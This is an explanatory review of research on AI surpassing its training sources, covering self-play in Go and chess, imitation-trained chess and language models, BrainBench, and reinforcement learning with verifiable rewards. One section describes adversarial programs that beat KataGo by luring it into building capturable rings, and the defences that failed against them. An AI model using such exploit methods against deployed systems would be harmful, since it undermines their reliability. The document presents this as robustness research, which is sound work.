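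AlphaZero repeated the success of self-play in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues describe three programs, one each for chess, shogi and Go, that learned starting from random play. They describe no versions trained on human games for comparison. Each of the three programs played 100 games at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
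|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating the games. AlphaZero also rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. In another 1,200 games against Stockfish that began from those openings, it won 290, lost 24 and drew the rest.

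Chess programs using human knowledge and fast search passed human level years before self-play did so without that knowledge. Stockfish, one of these already superhuman programs, searched about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000. AlphaZero's contribution was a single method that worked in three games with almost no changes.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained on a harder kind of game, a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see everything their opponent does. Its only reward was for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 (about 74% of games) and 32–18 (64%), and it came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public server. At these win rates, its lead over people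 is much smaller than AlphaGo Master's.

### Weak players that beat KataGo

All these results come from games against opponents that were trying to play well. Wang and colleagues instead looked for opponents that would beat KataGo by any legal means. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and is much stronger than the best humans.

Researchers trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random parameters and played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play it would have used its own.

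Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When KataGo played without search, this adversary tricked it into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

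Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is far above human level with 4,096 search simulations per move, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so if the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search examines, the search has little information to correct the error.

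The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is not a good Go player and loses to human amateurs. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become less common as players improve, but Wang and colleagues found one at a level far above the best humans.

People can also use this strategy. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

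In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalls that people first noticed this weakness around 2020 or 2021 and that other self-play programs shared it. Ordinary self-play could easily fail to expose it, because neither copy of a program plays to capture a ring that both evaluate as safe.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, to train it on positions it misjudged. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, the original adversary won none of 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move with a slightly different ring.

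In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer networks, along with two other defences. The first was an arms race in which they trained KataGo against an adversary, then a new adversary against KataGo, for nine rounds. The second used a vision transformer, a type of network that, unlike KataGo's, does not process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The table gives the results of new ring attacks on each defence. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers.

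| Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rows come from different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo.

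The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. KataGo also needed relatively little computing to learn to beat any fixed attack, but what it learned didn't carry over to new ones. People see little difference between the rings that beat the final version in the arms race and earlier rings, and find the new ones no harder to stop. A beginner can learn the idea from a short explanation, but KataGo seemed to need separate practice with each variation.

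KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from the old kind of network, because it learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, but they do not rule out that the problem lies with deep learning in general or that a much deeper transformer would do better. Attacking a network of the same design trained only on human games would help distinguish these explanations, because such a network might have the same weakness if rings are also rare in human play.

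### The position in 2026

In late 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still used the attack on KataGo as a leading example of exploiting a self-play program. KataGo has changed a good deal since Tseng and colleagues tested it. According to KataGo's website, its main training run switched to transformer networks in August and September 2026 and has generated more than 106 million training games. The developers say the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones.

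That does not show whether they resist ring attacks. KataGo's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a weakness that all of them share would hardly affect the ratings. The change to transformers is little reassurance either, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was still vulnerable to these attacks.

KataGo is still well ahead of people in ordinary play. In 2026 it played an official match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received two extra stones and more time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). He won, according to The Dong-Ilbo's headline, *Shin Jin-seo rallies to beat KataGo*.

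"Superhuman" in Go therefore means stronger than any person against opponents who try to play good moves, not better than people in every position or safe against every strategy a person could learn. An Elo rating does not show this difference because it averages over the opponents a program meets. Perfect play would meet the stricter standard, but self-play has not taken KataGo that far. The world's best player took a two-stone head start to make the match with KataGo even, while a researcher who knew about the rings gave KataGo a nine-stone head start and won.

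## Experiments on imitation: when models beat the sources they learned from

In theory, a model can beat its sources by removing their random errors, by relying on each specialist only for their own subject, or by combining facts that different people know. Several research teams have tested whether real networks do any of this. Some gains are large, but most consist of answers that at least one source could have given.

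### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with ChessFormer, a set of three chess models with 50 million parameters each. They started from about a billion games people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500.

Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models trained by predicting the next character. They never received the rules of chess, a view of the board, or a reward for good moves. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three reduced strengths. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

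At a temperature of 0.001, where the models almost always play their most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. A player rated 1500 would score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the first model was far stronger than any player it had learned from. The second was rated about 200 points above its best sources. The third did not surpass its sources, and none of the models did at a temperature of 1.

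A rating of 1500 is still an ordinary amateur level. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained by imitation can beat its sources by a wide margin, but it doesn't show whether such a model can beat strong players.

### A few decisive positions

To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the first model played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they also sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one.

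| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's three best moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per move. In many positions the temperature made little difference, while in some the gain was more than five points. This pattern fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The model made about 38 moves per game, so avoiding a few blunders could easily change the result.

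Even at the lowest temperature, the model found the best move less than a third of the time. The vote among its sources was therefore far from the perfect play the theory predicts when all errors are random. Stockfish's estimates are only a rough guide to these games, because they assume much better subsequent play than either side was likely to produce.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from low temperature when language models answered questions about Wikipedia articles. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the models beat their sources, because the researchers did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

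### Why the third model did not improve on its sources

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its sources made less varied mistakes. In their account, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, so removing those errors gives a rating of 1500. But a player rated 1500 lacks knowledge that a player rated 2000 has, so removing random errors is not enough to reach 2000.

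To test this, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000, less with the 1300 limit and least with the 1500 limit, as their explanation predicts. But this is a correlation across only three datasets. The measurement also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions almost never repeat and many decisive blunders probably happen.

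Network size alone doesn't seem to explain the third model's failure. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the three ChessFormer models on grandmasters' games. They did the same with a fourth network of the same size, which had first trained on Lichess games with no rating limit. The copies of the fourth network were clearly stronger, which is some evidence that a network of this size, playing without a board, can get much further than 1500.

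The grandmaster models also show that imitation can fall short of its sources. Frisoni and colleagues trained ten copies of the fourth network, each on the games of one grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen. The games had an average rating of 2,817. The copies chose their grandmaster's move in 45% to 50% of positions, but scored only 58% to 66% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which a grandmaster would beat nearly every time. Some losses were forfeits for illegal moves. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the average score of the five best copies rose from 64% to 77%, still far below their sources' level.

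Networks of the same size can play much better than the weak players they imitate but much worse than the strong ones. Blunders that vary from player to player are easy to remove, but a small network may be unable to reproduce the calculation behind a grandmaster's moves.

Frisoni and colleagues then merged the five best copies into one network with a router, a component that chooses which two to use at each step. The merged network scored about 69% against the weakest Stockfish, compared with 66% for the best single copy. It also did better than similar networks whose parts had trained on a random division of the same games. This suggests that choosing between different players' strengths helps, although the merged network beat only the copies, not the grandmasters.

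### Copying an engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind paper (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), tested imitation of a superhuman source, the chess engine Stockfish 16. The researchers took about 530 million positions from 10 million games played by people on Lichess and had Stockfish, at full strength, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, producing 15.3 billion estimates in total.

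The researchers trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates with a variant of the cross-entropy loss. The program uses the largest network to rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without looking further ahead. It reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Fewer than 2% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training set, so it did not reach this level by memorising positions.

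The same network's rating was only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why this was lower than its rating against people. The ratings of people and bots may not be comparable, people tend to resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. The program also used Stockfish to avoid drifting between plans when its top five moves all seemed almost certain to win.

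Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the common label "grandmaster" for such networks goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of classical chess, and online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings. The network is certainly a strong player by human standards, but it isn't clear that it beats the best humans.

It did not catch up with its teacher. In a tournament among the programs, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move had a rating of 2711 and the largest network 2299, a gap at which the network would score about 8% against its teacher. Larger networks came closer:

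| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The last doubling of the network's size brought 40 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, though the margins of error make this a very rough guess. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger network would be enough, and they consider their method "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle" (Stockfish).

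The experiment is strong evidence for Nardo's point that imitation is not limited to human level when the source is stronger than people. It also supports a weaker version of the ceiling claim, since the network performed worse than its source.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to get past such a limit by adding self-play to a different network, which the Leela Chess Zero project had trained to imitate the results of a tree search. After about two thousand training steps with a reward for winning, the share of puzzles the network solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its overall playing strength was the same or slightly higher. The original network had ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The extra training recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

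In this experiment, the reward promoted good moves that imitation had already made fairly likely. This is partly due to the method. The researchers added a penalty that kept the new network from dropping moves the old one favoured, and they say this penalty cannot drive the discovery of other moves. The run was also only two thousand steps, which is very short compared with training from scratch.

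### Simulated experts

Researchers can't control what each source knows when they use human games, so Abreu and colleagues invented a world with about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, and 54,500 facts about them. Each simulated expert had its own version of these facts, with some errors. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on short paragraphs generated from each expert's version. Because the names were new, the model could not have learned the facts anywhere else.

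In the first test, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts. For each remaining fact, the researchers replaced the correct name with a random one of the same type, such as a different country. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, four times the score of any expert. At a temperature of 1, it scored close to the experts' 20%.

This is a very favourable case for a vote. On average, 20 experts agree on the right answer. If the other 80 scatter their answers over 500 wrong names, no wrong name is likely to get more than three votes. Counting the votes perfectly would almost always give the right answer, so the trained network did somewhat worse than the ideal. Real people's mistakes are much less scattered, so the size of this gain is weak evidence of how much a model could gain from human text.

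The second test concerned specialists. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, and each expert knew some clusters much better than others. An expert who was right about a cluster with probability s included each fact from it with probability

α · s + (1 − α)

where α controls how closely the experts keep to what they know. Suppose that each expert knows 1% of the clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest. At α = 0.8, the experts include every fact from their own subjects and a fifth of the "facts" from all the others, so only about 5% of what they write is correct. At α = 0.99 about half of it is correct, and at α = 1 all of it is.

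Accuracy rose with α and became nearly perfect with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts, so the model knew about a hundred times as many facts as any one expert. But when experts write only what they know, the training text is all correct and the model only has to memorise it. The task is harder when people also write about subjects they don't understand. Some of the model's success in those cases may be due to the errors being random, since a vote can remove random errors.

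### Facts that no expert knew

None of the experts knew the answers in the third test, because each answer required linking two facts that different experts knew. An example question is "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?", where Glimmerhold is a name from the invented world.

For this task, Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, with a billion parameters. They trained it on text containing the single facts and up to 80,000 linked facts whose two parts came from the same expert's subject. They then tested it only on links between different experts' subjects.

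| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with the single facts rephrased in several ways | 37% |
| Writing down the middle step before answering | over 60% |

The model answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, so it usually had both facts it needed but failed to connect them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of linked examples in training, but each expert knew a limited number of links, which limited the supply of examples. Writing down the middle step helped far more than adding examples. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into one of selection, since an expert has already supplied the answer to each step.

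Without written steps, the gain over guessing was 14 percentage points, much smaller than in the first two tests. It was the only one of the three gains that came from answers no source could give. But each answer followed from facts in the training text by a rule that the text also illustrated.

These experiments could not have detected skill discovery, which Abreu and colleagues leave out of their framework. The researchers scored every answer against a fixed list of facts and the links between them, so a method or idea missing from the invented world could not raise a model's score.

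### Predicting the next token

People are also worse than language models at next-token prediction, the task the models train on. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people play a guessing game on a website. Players saw the beginning of a text from the internet, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and moved on to the next. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of texts. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player.

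Practice hardly improved people's accuracy. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. People did worse than the models partly because some tokens are fragments of words, which were unfamiliar to them. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably, but the models still did better.

A second game estimated people's perplexity, a measure calculated from cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Assigning probabilities to 50,000 tokens by hand is impractical, so 54 people compared pairs of tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. The estimate is less reliable than the first result, because the scoring heavily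 penalises people for expressing their confidence badly, and some players found it confusing.

The models' lead does not seem to come mainly from removing random errors. Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier study of a podcast transcript in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, while GPT-2 was right 36% of the time. If removing random errors were the main advantage, combining people's guesses should have closed more of the gap. A more likely cause is knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the possibility that models do better because they store more general knowledge than people, and Shlegeris and colleagues likewise mention knowledge of how often rare names occur.

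The players were guessing at texts that other people had written, so these results do not show that a model beats its sources in the sense of the averaging proof. GPT-2 was better than people at prediction but much worse at writing coherent text. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a good predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones.

According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, as language models get better at predicting words, their fit to data on how people read improves at first but worsens beyond a certain point.

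### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting the result of a new experiment is closer to finding something out than guessing the next word of a text, which the writer already knew. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 summaries of recent neuroscience papers. Neuroscientists changed the main result in each summary, for example by turning an increase into a decrease, but left the background and methods alone. Test-takers had to pick the real version.

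The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the less surprising version as its choice. On average, the 15 models were right 81.4% of the time and the 171 human experts 63.4%. Experts who rated their own knowledge of a topic in the top fifth reached only 66.2%. Guessing alone gives 50%, so these figures understate the difference. If test-takers know some answers and guess the rest, the experts knew about 27% of the answers and the models about 63%.

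Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the papers, and a small model that they trained only on earlier neuroscience papers also beat the experts. When they showed the models only the sentences containing the altered results, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were also using the description of the methods. Clumsy editing of the summaries is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' advantage over the experts, though it could explain some of it.

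The ability appears to come from a large number of patterns in past papers. When Luo and colleagues trained one model further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text, it improved by another three percentage points. Versions adapted for chat did slightly worse than the base models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests that success does not require reading or reasoning as a scientist would.

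BrainBench compares models with individual experts, so the models' advantage might partly come from pooling many people's knowledge. If experts were each right 63.4% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote of eleven would be right about 82% of the time, the same as the models. Real experts share many errors, so they would gain less from voting. But in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 only matched a group of experts. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts.

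In BrainBench, the correct answer was new to the models, and in that respect they went further than ChessFormer or the model trained on simulated specialists. However, the BrainBench models only chose between two results that people had written. Human scientists had thought of the question, designed the experiment and carried it out.

The lead also shrinks on a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) collected 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a free description of the result. The models had to state their answers instead of comparing two texts. Human experts were right about 20% of the time, and the 15 models ranged from 14% to 26%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

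The experts were better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated a question. On BrainBench, however, models chose more accurately when the differences in perplexity were larger, so a model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its written answers.

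## Experiments on language models: what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with RL on problems whose answers a program can check, and its scores on mathematics and coding tests often rise sharply. The model may have learned something new, as AlphaGo Zero did, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. To find out which, researchers compare the same model before and after RL. Some have also trained language models through self-play, without human-written problems.

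### Checking answers and reinforcing the ones that pass

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a set of problems and a checker. In mathematics, the checker compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on test cases. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and does not grade the reasoning.

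GRPO, a popular version of the method, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, in proportion to the scores. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

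GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model happens to write, because it lacks the search that AlphaGo Zero uses to find better ones. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a solution is less than one in a thousand.

### Base models overtake with enough attempts

A higher average score after RL could reflect either a new ability or more reliable use of an old one. Researchers therefore often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

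Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained with RL on mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did clearly better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models there had already had instruction tuning.

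During their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. Switching between six RL algorithms made little difference. Sampling 32 attempts per problem instead of eight helped slightly, and so did raising the trained model's temperature, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning remains "bounded by the base model". As further evidence, they report that the base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the RL-trained model solved. They also found that the base model's perplexity was as low on the RL-trained model's solutions as on the solutions the base model itself was most likely to write.

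The perplexity result covers only two problems, and a low perplexity cannot show that the base model would often find a solution, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in the solution. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would take the one decisive step only once in 10,000 times. That step raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%.

Imitation did better than RL in one of their comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Imitation thus widened the range of problems a model could solve while RL narrowed it, the reverse of their usual roles. But the copied solutions came from a much stronger model, which had itself been trained with RL.

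### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

It seems odd that rewarding correct answers could make a model worse at finding them. For example, take a test in which half the problems are of medium difficulty and half are hard. The base model solves each medium problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 2%. After RL, it solves the medium ones 90% of the time, but the hard ones only 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives these averages:

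| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

After reinforcement learning, the model is more than twice as likely to solve a problem in a single attempt. With 256 attempts, however, the base model solves almost all the problems, while the trained model misses most of the hard ones.

The decline on hard problems could happen even if training never rewards failing at them. Suppose that quick algebra solves the medium problems, while the hard ones require working through cases one by one. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85% of the time, so the hard problems rarely affect training. Meanwhile, training on the medium problems constantly rewards quick algebra. Because one network handles both, it becomes more likely to try quick algebra on the hard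 problems too.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* how this wastes most of the training. A small increase in the pass rate p raises pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. At k = 256, the multiplier is 256 for a problem with p = 0, about 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 1/8. If the model has solved a problem even once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 1. Further training on the problem can make success more reliable, but it can hardly raise pass@256 and keeps narrowing the range of approaches the model tries.

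In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 20 passes over 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Does longer or better training add abilities?

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change their result. NVIDIA researchers tried this in 2025 with ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). NVIDIA's later paper *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL showed many more training steps could expand what models can solve, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and the model stagnated or began to get worse. BroRL instead increases the number of attempts per problem.

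Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a more pessimistic paper that tracked which correct solutions models kept, gained and lost during RL. It found that current training can make a model more reliable at producing correct solutions it already finds, while it loses access to others. In some models, individual word choices became more varied while final answers became less varied, so varied wording is poor evidence that a model is still exploring.

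Chen and colleagues give the best direct evidence of gains. Throughout ordinary RL, they retested the model on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems, so overall pass@256 fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both of the harder tests. Since the model has no correct solutions to copy on such problems, training only makes the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other approaches.

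They then built a method that gives the most weight to problems the model has not yet solved. In the main experiment, it gives a weight of 6 to a problem with no successes and about 2.1 to a problem with one. It drops any problem the model solves in at least half of its attempts. The table compares this method with ordinary RL.

| Test | Base, 1 attempt | New method, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Ordinary RL, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
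|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

These results show that RL need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but they are weaker evidence that RL widens it. On the first three tests, the RL-trained model's pass@256 hardly differs from the base model's, and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three of 30 problems. The experiments also cover only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

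*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also suggests that preserving a base model's abilities is easier than adding new ones. It tests a method for preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage comes from keeping that ability. The study covers one model family and two mathematics tests.

In a small study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (November 2026) examined 13 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model from a single RL run on school-level word problems. They inserted arithmetic mistakes into worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well on every version, so the model's internal record of such mistakes had apparently not changed. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose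 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL improves the model's choice of answers rather than its reasoning, but their evidence is limited. A model could learn a new way to solve problems without changing how it represents a wrong sum. The first version they tested had also already had 200 steps of RL. The rise in pass@256 is too small to show much, since it amounts to three problems out of 128.

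### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k is a good way to detect training that only moves probability from one solution to another. If the base model solves a problem in ten of 256 attempts, RL did not create the ability to solve it. A fall in pass@k is also a loss for anyone who can check many attempts, for example by running unit tests. Someone with no checker cannot tell which attempts are right, so they may care much more about pass@1.

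Pass@k is less informative about what a model cannot do. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A problem can therefore count as unsolvable before RL and solvable afterwards even though the model always had some chance of solving it. At the other extreme, Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

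AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so in principle it could have played a superhuman game by luck, but self-play still taught it to play well. Likewise, whether a solution was "already in the base model" depends on how often the model would produce it. If reinforcement learning raises a language model's success rate from one in a billion attempts to one in two, the model has gained a new ability for practical purposes.

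Lucky guesses are another complication. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to AIME problems that the models rarely solved. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, and the RL-trained model to four of six. This suggests that most of these successes were not lucky guesses, but the sample is very small. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where code has to pass every test.

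Average pass@k can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. A model that starts solving 20 problems and stops solving 30 has the same pass@k as one that gains none and loses 10. Chen and colleagues distinguish these cases by counting gains and losses separately.

Even if RL never took a model beyond what its base model can produce, the model could still exceed human level, because that limit differs from what any one person can do. The chess models trained on weak players had already beaten those players by imitation alone, and RL can go further by favouring correct answers that the base model gives only rarely.

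### Long solutions from more reliable steps

Making existing skills more reliable can create new abilities when a problem needs many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time without having had to discover a new step.

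*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, using theory and experiments, that getting better at solvable sub-tasks lets a model build solutions that were previously absent. Models may not combine their skills as easily as the arithmetic requires.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not practised. They still struggled with some nested structures more than with others that had the same number of levels.

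In other experiments, RL improved a skill only when the model already had a basic form of it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models were trained to solve chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts in models that had first imitated solutions to two-part chains, but RL on the longer chains did not improve models that had learned only the separate parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study in which RL taught models to combine skills they already had.

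The training problems also make a large difference. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs, trained models on the pairs with RL, and tested the models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69%, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78% after training on pairs and 58% after training on single problems.

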